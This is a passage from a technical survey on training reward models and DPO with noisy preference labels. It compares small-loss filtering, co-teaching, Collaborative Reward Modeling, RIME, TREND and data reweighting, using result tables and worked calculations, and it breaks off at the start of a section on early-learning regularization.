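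The flip rate determines how high a pair's loss must be before its label is more likely flipped than correct. If each label is flipped with probability ε, and the model's probability p for the recorded label reliably estimates the chance that the chosen response is better, then a correct label has weight (1 − ε)p and a flipped one has weight ε(1 − p). A flip is more likely when p < ε, which means a loss above −log ε. This threshold is 1.61 at a flip rate of 20% and 3.0 at 5%. At a 20% flip rate, a pair with a loss of 1.0 still has about a 70% chance of being correctly labelled.

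A model that has fitted noisy labels has smaller margins, which lowers the threshold. If it has averaged over the flips perfectly, the threshold becomes −log(2ε(1 − ε)), or 1.14 at a flip rate of 20%. This is well above log 2, the loss beyond which the model disagrees with the label, so at moderate flip rates disagreement alone is weak evidence of an error.

Small-loss selection fails to remove flipped labels that match the model's predictions. If annotators tend to choose longer answers regardless of quality, the model learns to do the same, and their mistakes get a low loss. The filter then keeps those mistakes and discards pairs in which a more careful annotator chose a better, shorter answer.

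### Loss over several epochs

Zhang and colleagues tracked each pair's loss over a whole training run, instead of in a single batch, for about 17,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF. For each pair, they computed the mean and variance of the loss across epochs, and the accuracy, meaning the share of epochs in which the model scored the chosen response higher.

They then called the half of the pairs with the lowest mean loss "robust", the half with the highest mean loss "non-robust", and the half with the highest variance "ambiguous". One non-robust pair has a chosen response that explains how to hide evidence and a rejected response that declines to help. In another, a new cat owner asks what to buy, and the chosen response is "What do you want to know?" One ambiguous pair has two long, similarly useful answers about making pizza.

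The researchers trained a reward model on each group and one on all the data, and used each model to train a language model with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then compared the resulting answers with those of a baseline that had only had supervised fine-tuning:

| Training pairs | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7 / 37.7 / 21.6% | 64.3 / 18.0 / 17.7% |
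| All pairs | 32.0 / 43.0 / 25.0% | 40.3 / 39.0 / 20.7% |
| Non-robust half | 20.3 / 49.7 / 30.0% | 34.0 / 46.0 / 20.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3 / 27.3 / 47.4% | 23.3 / 58.7 / 18.0% |

The robust half gave better results than the full dataset. On harmlessness, the lead of wins over losses rose from 20 points to 47. On helpfulness, it rose from 7 points to 19, but this gain is less certain. If each figure comes from 300 prompts, as in the paper's other comparisons with GPT-4, the difference is about two standard errors.

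The groups overlap, although the paper describes them as separate kinds of pair. The robust and non-robust halves together make up the whole dataset, so every ambiguous pair also belongs to one of them. The ambiguous half's poor results may come partly from high-loss pairs that it shares with the non-robust half.

A 50% cut also puts many correct labels in the non-robust half. If a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels are wrong and all the wrong ones have high losses, half of the non-robust labels are still correct. This may explain why the non-robust half did only moderately worse than the full dataset and still won more often than it lost on harmlessness. The result supports removing high-loss pairs from this dataset, but it doesn't show that most of them are mislabelled.

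The study also selected its pairs after a complete training run and then trained new models on them. A filter that works batch by batch has to use scores from a partly trained model, and the pairs it selects early affect the scores it uses later.

### How many flips the filter finds

To measure noise detection, Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, trained their models and treated the 40% of pairs with the highest final loss as detected noise. Flipped pairs made up 78% of this group for a standard reward model and 83% for their own method, in which two models select each other's training pairs. Choosing pairs at random would give 40%.

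For every 1,000 training pairs, 400 of them flipped, these figures mean the following:

| | Standard model | Two-model method |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded: flipped / correct | 312 / 88 | 332 / 68 |
| Kept: flipped / correct | 88 / 512 | 68 / 532 |
| Flip rate among kept pairs | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Share of correct pairs discarded | 14.7% | 11.3% |

The last two rows match because the share of pairs discarded equals the flip rate, so for every flipped pair that is kept, a correct pair is discarded.

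Reducing the flip rate from 40% to 14.7% is a large improvement, raising the best-fitting margin from 0.4 to about 1.8 on a group of similar pairs where one response is obviously better. But the remaining flips are a biased sample, because they are the ones whose labels the model agrees with. They therefore lie on close pairs or on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Most of the 88 discarded pairs with correct labels could have corrected the model.

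The standard model had trained on all the flips before the final measurement, while the two-model method had left out many of them. Loss is less informative once a model has trained on a pair, so part of the two-model method's five-point advantage may come from having memorized less. Some of the detected pairs that were presumed correct may also have been mislabeled in the original data.

Better data should lead to a better reward model, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues also tested a single model that filters each batch by its own loss. Trained on HH-RLHF, it scored 71.2% on RewardBench with no added label flips, 70.4% with 20% and 67.6% with 40%, which is three to five points above the standard model at each noise level. However, a single model trained on the pairs in order from easy to hard, with no filter, scored two to four points higher than the filtering model. Confirmation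 bias in the filtering model is one possible reason.

### How much to keep

The share to discard would ideally depend on the flip rate, which is unknown outside experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data to estimate it. Even then, the best share isn't obvious. They varied it in their two-model method, with these RewardBench results after training on HH-RLHF:

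| Share discarded | No flips added | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| 20% | 77.6% | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| 30% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 74.4% |
| 40% | 76.1% | 71.5% | 69.8% |

At a flip rate of 20%, discarding anywhere from 10% to 30% of the pairs gives nearly the same score, while discarding 40% lowers the score by more than four points. At a flip rate of 40%, the best choice is to discard 30%, which is less than the share of flipped pairs. Discarding 40% does as badly as discarding 10%. Differences of a point or so in the table may be due to chance. In their main experiments with no added flips and with 40% flips, the researchers discarded the shares that score highest here, so those results may be slightly optimistic.

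A simple calculation suggests why discarding fewer pairs than are mislabeled can help. If 40% of the labels are flipped and the filter discards 30% of the pairs, even a perfect ranking leaves 14.3% flips among the kept pairs, and a real ranking leaves more. But the last pairs the filter would discard are the least certain ones, and a growing share of their labels is correct, so discarding them removes useful pairs about as fast as harmful ones.

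Very easy pairs are also a poor basis for training. Wang and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF by the average margin across ten models and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The tenth with the highest margins did not produce the best model. Training loss on it fell quickly to zero while validation loss rose, which they attribute to superficial patterns in those pairs. A strict loss cut-off would keep exactly these pairs. This is a reason to start by removing only a small share of pairs, perhaps 10 to 20%, and to remove more only if accuracy on relabelled held-out pairs improves.

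### Votes, flips and soft labels

A single model's loss on a pair depends partly on chance, such as the order of the training data. Wang and colleagues reduced this randomness by averaging the margins of their ten seven-billion-parameter models, each trained on the data in a different order. The average margin was below zero for about 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those pairs.

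They then sorted held-out pairs by average margin into groups of 500 and compared the original labels with GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest margins, 54.4% around a margin of zero, and only 16.4% in the group with the lowest margins. Because GPT-4 makes errors and may share some of the models' preferences, these figures don't measure label quality directly. Still, they show that a strongly negative average margin is much better evidence of a flip than a slightly negative one.

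Reward models trained on single tenths of the data showed the same progression. The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than chance on the validation set, and the next two produced models with an accuracy of about 50%. All the higher tenths were useful. However, the voting only averages out differences between training runs. Ten models trained on the same data from the same starting weights can make the same error, and the vote will then go against a correct label.

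A developer can also reverse suspicious labels instead of discarding the pairs, as Wang and colleagues did. With the standard model's detection figures above, reversing all 400 high-loss labels corrects 312 flips but adds 88 new errors to the 88 flips that went undetected. All 1,000 pairs remain, and 17.6% of them are wrong. Discarding the same 400 pairs leaves 600, of which 14.7% are wrong. Reversal therefore gives 824 correct labels instead of 512, but the error rate is slightly higher and the new errors all agree with the model's existing ranking.

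Label smoothing is a milder correction. It replaces the loss L(m) with

(1 − α) L(m) + α L(−m)

so the training loss is lowest at a finite margin, log((1 − α)/α), instead of falling without limit. Wang and colleagues applied it to pairs with a negative average margin. They combined it with an adaptive margin, which asks for a larger score difference on pairs with a higher average margin μ. Their printed formula places μ outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on the gradient, so the intended loss is presumably L(m − μ). In this form it also softens suspicious labels. With m and μ both at −2, the size of the gradient falls from 0.88 to 0.50.

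The results depend on which labels are used for testing. On the original validation labels, the ordinary reward model did better than the models trained on reversed or smoothed labels, peaking at about 4,500 steps and then declining. On pairs relabelled by GPT-4, and on pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label, the ordinary model's accuracy fluctuated, while the corrected models stayed stable and did better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model had fitted noise shared by the training and validation sets. A developer who tests a filter only on the original labels could therefore reject one that works.

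Reinforcement learning was steadier with the corrected reward models. Without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the language model trained with the ordinary reward model began to drift rapidly late in training. GPT-4 preferred answers from the language models trained with the corrected reward models, clearly for harmful prompts and less so for helpful ones. Each comparison used only 100 prompts.

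### Two thresholds for robots and simulated agents

In preference-based reinforcement learning, selecting a fixed share of pairs is harder to justify because the agent's behaviour changes during training. New comparisons may have a high loss only because they show behaviour that the reward model hasn't seen before. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses two loss thresholds instead. It keeps labels whose loss is below the lower threshold, reverses those whose loss is above the upper one and leaves out the pairs in between. The thresholds apply to the divergence between the label and the model's prediction, which equals the Bradley–Terry loss whenever the label names a winner.

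The lower threshold starts from a bound. If every correctly labelled pair has a loss of at most ρ, then every flipped pair has a loss of at least

−log(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2

When ρ is 0.3, flipped pairs must have a loss of at least 1.35, which leaves a wide gap between their losses and those of correctly labelled pairs. The gap closes when ρ reaches log 2, so the bound separates the two only if the model already ranks every correctly labelled pair correctly. Real models misrank some of these pairs. To allow for unfamiliar behaviour, Cheng and colleagues add a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses to the threshold. The multiple falls from three to one during training, so the filter becomes stricter over time.

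The upper threshold is fixed at a loss of 3 log 10, about 6.9, where the model gives the recorded label a probability of one in a thousand. Losses this large can occur because the model sums rewards between −1 and 1 over 50 time steps, so margins can reach 100. Losses from a language-model reward model would rarely reach this threshold. One of the pairs that Wang and colleagues present as clearly mislabelled, about how to study for a test, has an average margin of −5.86 and would not reach it.

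Cheng and colleagues also warm-start the reward model. Before any comparisons arrive, the agent explores and receives a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward model learns to predict this reward, so it doesn't start from random weights when it is used to judge the first labels.

They tested the method on simulated walking and manipulation tasks with 30% of the labels flipped. The first two columns below show the total reward per episode, and the last two show the success rate. The method builds on the PEBBLE algorithm. The second row adds small-loss selection to PEBBLE, gradually raising the share of discarded pairs to 30%.

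| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| PEBBLE, highest losses discarded | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| PEBBLE, label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Simply discarding the pairs with the highest losses accounts for much of the improvement, especially on the quadruped and button tasks. However, the maximum share of pairs it could discard equaled the true flip rate, which real users would not know. Label smoothing, applied to all labels equally, hardly helped.

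In an ablation, RIME without the warm start scored 457 on the walker task and 64.7% on the button task, below the simple small-loss rule on both. With the warm start but neither threshold, it scored 483 and 25.8%. The two thresholds alone were thus no better than keeping a fixed share of pairs in this test, and the full method's lead seems to come from combining them with a model whose predictions are sensible from the start. The ranking of the weaker variants is uncertain because results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 140 to 250 points on the walker task.

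Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with human labels. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels for training a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts. The robot trained with RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips, and RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE. This is encouraging because the errors came from people, but the test covered only one task and five annotators.

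### Weighting pairs by their effect on trusted data

All of these methods judge a label by whether a model agrees with it. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) instead judge each pair by whether training on it improves the model on a small set of trusted pairs. They multiply the loss of each training pair by a weight, which starts at 1. After all or part of a training run, they compute how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss on the trusted pairs. They raise the weights whose increase would lower this loss, reduce the others, and repeat. This method can give a large weight to a difficult but correctly labeled pair that small-loss selection would discard.

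The main experiments used 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and a reward model with half a billion parameters. With 6,796 trusted pairs from mathematics, science and coding, the weights reduced the loss on separate test pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gave all responses the same score would have a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned little of use in these subjects. Weighting had a loss of 0.578 in a comparison with methods that estimate each pair's influence and keep only the most helpful pairs, and the best of those methods had a loss of 0.619. Small-loss selection was not among the main baselines.

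Much of this improvement probably comes from finding relevant pairs rather than wrong labels, because the training data covered general conversation and the test did not. In a second experiment, closer to the problem of label noise, Driss and colleagues mixed in up to 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. These lowered performance in ordinary training, and weighting restored it in almost all cases. The weights of the bot comparisons fell as the procedure went on. Driss and colleagues did not flip labels at random, so the experiment doesn't measure what share of individual wrong labels the method would find.

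Adjusting the weights takes a lot of computation because each round requires a full training run, and weighting began to be worth that computation after about four rounds. Driss and colleagues reduce the computation by learning a rule with 4,609 parameters that predicts a pair's weight from numerical representations of its prompt and responses. A rule learned on about 50,000 pairs with the small model also improved models of up to seven billion parameters, including on pairs it had not been trained on. Such a rule should work well for types of data that are generally unreliable. It is less suited to isolated mistakes, which have little in common except that the worse response is marked as chosen.

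The method also needs labels that the developer trusts, but perhaps not many. For every total number of specialist pairs that Driss and colleagues tested, it worked best to reserve 250 for setting the weights and train on the rest. Those 250 labels influence the weight of every other pair. If the people who wrote them also favour longer answers, the weights will favour training pairs that teach the same bias.

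## Co-teaching with two or three reward models

A reward model that filters its own training data tends to keep the mistakes it has already made. If it overrates long answers, its filter drops pairs correctly labeled in favor of the short answer and keeps pairs wrongly labeled in favor of the long one. Training on the remaining pairs makes the model overrate length a little more, which makes the filter slightly more biased for the next batch. More data of the same kind won't correct this confirmation bias, because the filter removes the pairs that could. Co-teaching adds a second model to try to break this loop.

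### The original algorithm

Han and colleagues train two networks, A and B, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each batch,

1. both networks compute the loss on every example,
2. each network picks the share R of the batch on which its own loss is lowest, and
3. A updates its weights on B's picks, and B updates its weights on A's.

The share R starts at 100% and falls with the epoch number T:

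R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/T_k, 1)

τ is the largest share of examples to drop, and T_k is the number of epochs it takes to reach that share. Han and colleagues set T_k to 10 and τ to the noise rate, which they knew because they had injected the noise. With 20% noise, R falls by two percentage points per epoch until it reaches 80%. Training on every example at first does little harm because the networks fit wrong labels only later.

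Exchanging selected examples between the two networks helped most under heavy, systematic noise. When 45% of the labels in each class were changed to one particular other class, a single network that selected its own training examples reached 80.9% accuracy on handwritten digits and 58.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Co-teaching reached 87.6% and 72.6%. With 20% symmetric noise, co-teaching led by less than two percentage points on both datasets.

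Dropping somewhat more examples than were mislabelled also helped. On the digits with 45% pair flipping, raising τ to 1.25 times the noise rate lifted accuracy from 87.6% to 97.9%, but raising it to 1.5 times the noise rate lowered accuracy to 69.5%. In the reward-model experiments described above, however, the best share to discard at a 40% flip rate was 30%. Discarding a preference pair may lose the only example of a particular distinction, a smaller risk with thousands of images of each digit.

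### Do two reward models make different errors?

Han and colleagues argue that networks with different starting weights learn different boundaries between classes and therefore miss different wrong labels. A wrong label that passes one network's filter affects the other network's weights first, and the other network's filter may reject similar errors in the next batch.

The exchange does not in itself put fewer flipped labels into training. If A and B are equally accurate, B's picks contain as many flips as A's own picks would. The benefit comes from which pairs A receives. Suppose each model misranks 30% of the pairs, and its filter drops exactly those pairs whose labels contradict its ranking. Selecting for itself, A would never train on a correct label for a pair it misranks. In co-teaching, it trains on that label whenever B ranks the pair correctly. If the two models' errors have a correlation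 of ρ, B shares a fraction 0.3 + 0.7ρ of A's errors:

| Error correlation ρ | A's errors that B shares | A's misranked pairs with correct labels that B passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.24 | 47% | 53% |
| 0.37 | 56% | 44% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Two reward models with the same pretrained base start out almost identical. They differ only in their randomly initialized output layers, and because both see the same batches, the order of the data can't make them diverge. The two middle rows use correlations from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models that judge answers. Two judges trained from the same seven-billion-parameter model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11. These judges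 were trained by reinforcement learning and do not output a score from an added layer, so the figures are only a rough guide to how reward models behave. They suggest that co-teaching from a shared base loses only part of its advantage.

Evidence from reward models is mixed. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models for summaries and found much less agreement between models with different pretraining seeds than between models with the same one. When one model's highest-scored output was selected, other models from the same pretraining run also overestimated its quality. Co-teaching cannot remove errors that the models share. By contrast, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten output layers on a single frozen two-billion-parameter model, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and the ten still disagreed on RewardBench pairs. This disagreement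 helps co-teaching only if it concerns which response is better, since models can give different scores and still rank the responses the same way.

Training can also make two networks more alike. Yu, Han and colleagues (*How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, 2019) used co-teaching to train two small networks on handwritten digits and measured the difference between their outputs. The difference came mainly from the random starting weights and shrank over the epochs, until each network was in effect selecting its own training examples. Reward models train for far fewer epochs, so they have less time to become alike, but they start out much more similar.

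Yu and colleagues proposed co-teaching+, which first discards every example on which the two networks make the same prediction and then exchanges low-loss examples from the rest. If two reward models, A and B, rank a pair differently, exactly one of them matches the label. The pairs with the lowest loss for A are therefore pairs that B ranks against the label, so B trains mostly on labels that contradict it. This keeps the models different but leaves little data. If they agree on 85% of pairs, a batch of 64 shrinks to about ten before the low-loss selection, and close pairs are probably overrepresented among them.

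A simpler way to get different errors is to start from different pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues paired a larger reward model with a smaller one, and both did better than with standard training.

### Collaborative Reward Modeling

Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM) is Zhang and colleagues' two-model version of co-teaching. Its detection of flipped labels is covered in the discussion of small-loss selection. Before each epoch, CRM sorts the whole dataset by reward margin, from highest to lowest, and forms batches in that order. In every batch, each model trains on the low-loss pairs that the other selected. The sorting is meant to keep the two models at a similar level, so that each remains a useful check on the other.

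CRM also differs from the original algorithm in its schedule. It discards a fixed share of examples from the first batch on and trains for two epochs instead of 200. At the start of the first epoch, neither model has learned from any preference labels, so the initial order should be close to arbitrary. If so, the sorting must have most of its intended effect in the second epoch.

In the main experiments, both models started from Llama-3.2-3B and trained with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 64 pairs. The researchers discarded 20% of each batch when they flipped none or 20% of the labels, and 30% when they flipped 40%. The table gives CRM's accuracy, with its lead over the standard reward model in brackets.

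| Training data and test | No flips added | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, held-out pairs | 72.4% (+4.3) | 70.4% (+4.0) | 61.1% (+1.1) |
| HH-RLHF, RewardBench | 77.6% (+11.1) | 76.2% (+10.4) | 74.4% (+9.9) |
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 73.6% (+1.0) | 71.7% (+4.4) | 64.1% (+1.5) |
| UltraFeedback, RewardBench | 74.6% (+2.9) | 74.0% (+3.8) | 72.1% (+5.6) |
| Skywork-Reward, RewardBench | 86.2% (+2.3) | 78.8% (+9.4) | 69.4% (+8.8) |

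CRM beat the standard model in every comparison, but other methods sometimes beat CRM. On the held-out UltraFeedback pairs, a loss-correction method beat it by 0.05 points with no added flips, and a method that reduces the influence of suspicious pairs did so by 1.15 points at a 40% flip rate. On the harmlessness part of RMB, another reward-model benchmark, two methods that adjust the loss outperformed CRM at a 20% flip rate, one by three points.

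The largest gain in the table, 11.1 points, is uncertain. It is measured from the standard model's RewardBench score of 66.53% when trained on HH-RLHF with no added flips. The table gives the same overall score, and the same scores in all four benchmark categories, for the standard model trained on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, so one of these entries is probably a copying error. If the HH-RLHF entry is wrong, the size of the gain is unknown. The 10.4-point gain at a 20% flip rate does not depend on that entry.

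Most of the improvement at high flip rates is in one RewardBench category, reasoning. These are the category scores with 40% of the labels flipped:

| Training data and model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, standard | 90.5% | 48.5% | 82.5% | 63.6% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| UltraFeedback, CRM | 82.7% | 48.0% | 60.4% | 82.9% | 72.1% | 68.5% |
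| Skywork-Reward, standard | 67.3% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 61.5% | 60.6% | 61.6% |
| Skywork-Reward, CRM | 74.9% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 78.6% | 69.4% | 66.9% |

The overall score gives extra weight to reasoning. With equal weights, CRM falls behind the standard model on UltraFeedback because CRM's safety score is 22 points lower, assuming the standard model's row is correct. The HH-RLHF results are similar, with an equal-weight mean of 67.3% for CRM and 68.8% for the standard model. The Skywork-Reward results are more convincing because CRM stays ahead under either weighting. For a developer who cares about safety, the separate category scores are more useful than the overall score.

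CRM's lead was smaller on RM-Bench and both parts of RMB, where it ranged from 1.3 to 6.4 points across the three flip rates.

Zhang and colleagues also used the reward models for reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 compare the resulting answers with those of a supervised fine-tuning baseline on 300 prompts per test. Replacing the standard reward model with CRM raised the margin of wins over losses from 7 to 30 points for helpfulness, from 19 to 39 for harmlessness and from 4 to 39 for summaries. These gains are too large to be due to the choice of prompts alone.

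### How much of the gain comes from removing noise?

To separate the parts of CRM, Zhang and colleagues trained several variants on HH-RLHF. These are their RewardBench scores with 40% of the labels flipped:

| Variant | Score | Gain over standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 64.42% | – |
| Filtering by the model's own loss | 67.56% | 3.14 |
| Sorting, no filtering | 71.50% | 7.08 |
| Exchange, no sorting | 72.25% | 7.83 |
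| Full CRM | 74.36% | 9.94 |

The exchange without sorting is close to plain co-teaching. It beats filtering by the model's own loss by 4.7 points, which is the most direct evidence here that confirmation bias affects reward models. The exact contribution of the exchange is unclear because the description of the self-filtering variant doesn't specify whether that model also trained on sorted data. If it did, it should be compared with full CRM, and the exchange adds 6.8 points. In that case, adding a self-filter to sorted data also lowered the model's score by almost four points.

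The gap between the self-filtering model and full CRM hardly changes as flips are added, at 6.4 points with none, 5.8 at 20% and 6.8 at 40%. Confirmation bias would be expected to widen the gap, though, because more flips give the filter more errors to reinforce. HH-RLHF already contains many wrong labels, which may partly explain why the gap is large even without added flips.

The sorting result is harder to explain as noise removal, because sorting discards no pairs yet produces 71% of the full gain on its own. The gains from sorting and exchanging selections also overlap. Measured separately, they add up to almost 15 points, but the two methods together yield less than 10. Once a model trains on sorted data, exchanging selections adds only 2.9 points.

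Sorting the data by margin should even make the filter worse, because each batch then contains pairs with similar margins. The early batches consist mostly of pairs with trustworthy labels, and the late ones mostly of pairs with suspect labels. A filter that discards a fixed share of every batch therefore has to discard good pairs from the early batches and keep bad ones in the late batches.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 pairs have flipped labels, and a filter discards 30% of each batch. If 78% of the 400 lowest-margin pairs are flipped, which was the standard model's detection rate in the earlier experiment, those pairs contain 312 flips. If CRM sorts the data, the filter can discard only 120 of those 400 pairs, so at least 192 flips remain. Even if the filter catches every flip in the early batches, 27% of the 700 kept pairs are flipped. If margins within a batch are too similar to help identify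 flips, the flipped share stays at 40%.

With shuffled batches, the filter could discard roughly the 300 most suspicious pairs in the whole dataset. At the same detection rate, 24% of the remaining labels would be flipped, or 14% with a perfect ranking. Shuffling should therefore leave cleaner data than sorting, but in the experiment, sorting raised the score of the exchange from 72.25% to 74.36%. The second model may improve the filter somewhat, because its margins within a sorted batch need not be similar, but it cannot change the limit on how many pairs each late batch loses.

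Sorting may help by letting the model learn general patterns from consistent examples before it trains on conflicting ones. It could also act as a soft filter if the learning rate falls during training, because the suspicious pairs at the end would change the weights less than they would in a random order. Sorting by the absolute size of the margin instead could distinguish these explanations. This would still put clear pairs before close ones, but a flipped label would no longer move a pair to the end. Repeating the test with a constant learning rate would show how much of the benefit comes from weaker late updates.

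The main results support the noise-removal explanation more on some datasets than on others. If CRM worked mainly by removing flipped labels, its lead should grow as more labels are flipped. On Skywork-Reward, which has relatively clean labels, the lead rises from 2.3 to about 9 points. On UltraFeedback, the RewardBench lead roughly doubles. On HH-RLHF, it falls slightly, from 11.1 to 9.9. HH-RLHF already contains errors that CRM can remove without any added flips, but these don't explain why the gain with 40% of labels flipped is 9.9 points on RewardBench and only 1.1 on held-out pairs. If a quarter of the held-out labels are wrong at random, a measured gain of 1.1 points corresponds to a real gain of about 2.3, still far below 9.9.

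Noise removal therefore plausibly explains much of the gain on Skywork-Reward. On HH-RLHF, where the ablation was run, CRM seems to improve generalization to other kinds of prompts in ways that have little to do with finding wrong labels. An ablation on Skywork-Reward, with and without added label flips, would be more informative than the existing one.

### Ensembling and compute

CRM trains two models, so part of its advantage could come from using more compute. It doesn't come from averaging two scores, because Zhang and colleagues score the two reward models separately. By contrast, the ensemble they use as a control trains its models independently and combines them only when scoring responses. For reinforcement learning, they use only the CRM model that does better on held-out pairs. Choosing the better model gives CRM a small advantage over a method that trains a single model, but probably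 not an advantage of several points.

To control for compute, they compared two CRM models of three billion parameters with a single model of seven billion, all based on Qwen language models. Costs are relative to standard training of one three-billion-parameter model:

| Setup | RewardBench | Computation | Memory | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 3B model | 69.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
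| One 7B model | 73.0% | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| CRM with two 3B models | 77.2% | 2.60 | 2.00 | 2.20 |

CRM scores 4.3 points higher than the larger model. It uses 12% more computation but less memory and slightly less time, so extra compute alone evidently does not explain its advantage. After training, a developer can deploy just one of the small models, which needs fewer resources to run than the large one.

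Counting forward and backward passes explains the figure of 2.60. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation and a backward pass takes two, standard training uses three units per pair. With 20% of the pairs discarded, each CRM model uses one unit to score each pair and three more to train on each of the remaining 80%, for an average of 3.4 units per pair. Two models use 6.8 units, and one extra forward pass for sorting brings the total to 7.8, which is 2.6 times the computation of standard training.

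By the same count, sorting without a second model raises the computation by only a third. In the HH-RLHF ablation, sorting added 7.1 points, and full CRM added another 2.9 with almost twice the computation. It makes sense for developers with limited compute to try sorting first and check that it helps on their own data.

### The DPO version

CRM also works without a separate reward model. In its DPO version, two language models train together, and each uses the DPO margin to select pairs for the other. Zhang and colleagues trained them for two epochs and again had GPT-4 compare their answers with the supervised baseline's. The table shows wins minus losses in percentage points, with ordinary DPO first and CRM second.

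| Test | No flips added | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72 / 76 | 67 / 75 | 57 / 69 |
| Harmlessness | 42 / 57 | 39 / 56 | 52 / 54 |
| Summaries | 37 / 35 | 12 / 29 | −7 / 22 |

The summary results fit the noise-removal explanation well. With no added flips, CRM leads by 35 points and DPO by 37. As flips increase, DPO loses its lead while CRM keeps most of its own. The helpfulness results show the same trend more weakly. On harmlessness, CRM's advantage over DPO almost vanishes at 40% flips, but only because ordinary DPO does better there than with clean labels. Flipped labels are unlikely to make a model safer, so that result probably reflects the test's variability more than either method.

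For DPO, the benefit of training two language models together depends on how noisy the labels are. Both models benefit when labels are flipped. At a 40% flip rate, the first model wins 80% of the helpfulness comparisons, 71% of the harmlessness comparisons and 43% of the summary comparisons, and the second wins 81%, 73% and 47%. With no added flips, the second model only matches ordinary DPO's win rate on helpfulness and falls three points short of it on summaries.

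### Three reward models for robot tasks

In preference-based reinforcement learning, reward models are usually small networks with random starting weights, so the original argument that differently initialized networks make different errors applies more directly. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. In every batch, model 1 selects low-loss pairs for model 2, model 2 selects for model 3, and model 3 selects for model 1. An error therefore has to pass through two other models before it returns to the model that made it.

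Huang and colleagues chose three reward models because earlier algorithms averaged three, and because an odd number avoids ties. The second reason doesn't apply to the selection, because the cycle involves no voting. The experiments compare the cycle with self-selection but not with an exchange between two models, so the benefit of the third model is unclear.

The method also uses one to three expert demonstrations of each task. The agent first learns to imitate them, which replaces the opening phase of the PEBBLE algorithm, where the agent earns a reward for exploring unfamiliar states. During reinforcement learning, demonstrations initially make up half of each batch of the agent's training data, and this share falls to a quarter over the first 50,000 steps. The demonstrations train only the agent, but they can improve the reward models indirectly, because a more competent agent produces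 behaviour that is more informative to compare.

The tests used three simulated tasks for a robot arm: pressing a button, opening a drawer and hammering a nail. A program labelled the comparisons according to the true reward, and the researchers flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. Each reward model passed 60% of a batch to the next model. With 40% of the labels flipped, the robot succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on each task, averaged over five runs. PEBBLE and RIME, described earlier, did worse at every flip rate, even when given the same demonstrations.

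An ablation on the button task with 40% of labels flipped tested the three-model exchange and the demonstration separately. PEBBLE alone failed completely. Adding the exchange raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration as well raised it to about 90%. Adding the demonstration without the exchange prevented total failure but did not lead to good performance. The main results therefore depend on both components, and performance is likely to be much lower without demonstrations.

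On the hammer task, Huang and colleagues let each model train on its own low-loss pairs instead of passing them to another model. This worked better than no filtering but worse than the cycle, as in the HH-RLHF ablation. At a 40% flip rate, about 80% of the labels that the cycle selected were correct, so filtering halved the flip rate. For every 1,000 pairs, it kept about 480 correct and 120 flipped ones, and discarded about 120 correct and 280 flipped ones. Keeping between 50% and 65% of the pairs gave broadly similar results, although performance could suffer towards either end of that range.

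The most realistic test replaced the random flips with the errors of an actual annotator, Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Flash. It compared pictures of the robot's behaviour on the drawer task, and 36.4% of its labels were wrong. An existing method that learns from such labels without filtering succeeded in about 20% of attempts, or 40% with one demonstration, while TREND succeeded in about 90%. On the other two tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and both methods performed poorly. Exchanging labels between models cannot help much when about half of the labels are wrong.

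## Early-learning regularization and early stopping

Early-learning regularization (ELR) keeps every pair, unlike small-loss selection and co-teaching, which leave out pairs that look mislabeled. It adds a penalty to the loss that weakens or reverses an update when the label contradicts the model's earlier predictions. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) developed ELR for image classifiers in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, and trained most of them for 100 epochs or more. Reward models usually train for one epoch, and this difference matters more than the switch from class labels to pairwise comparisons.

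### The original method

For each training image, ELR stores a target t, which is a running average of the probabilities the model has given to each class. Whenever the image comes up, the target changes to

t ← βt + (1 − β)p

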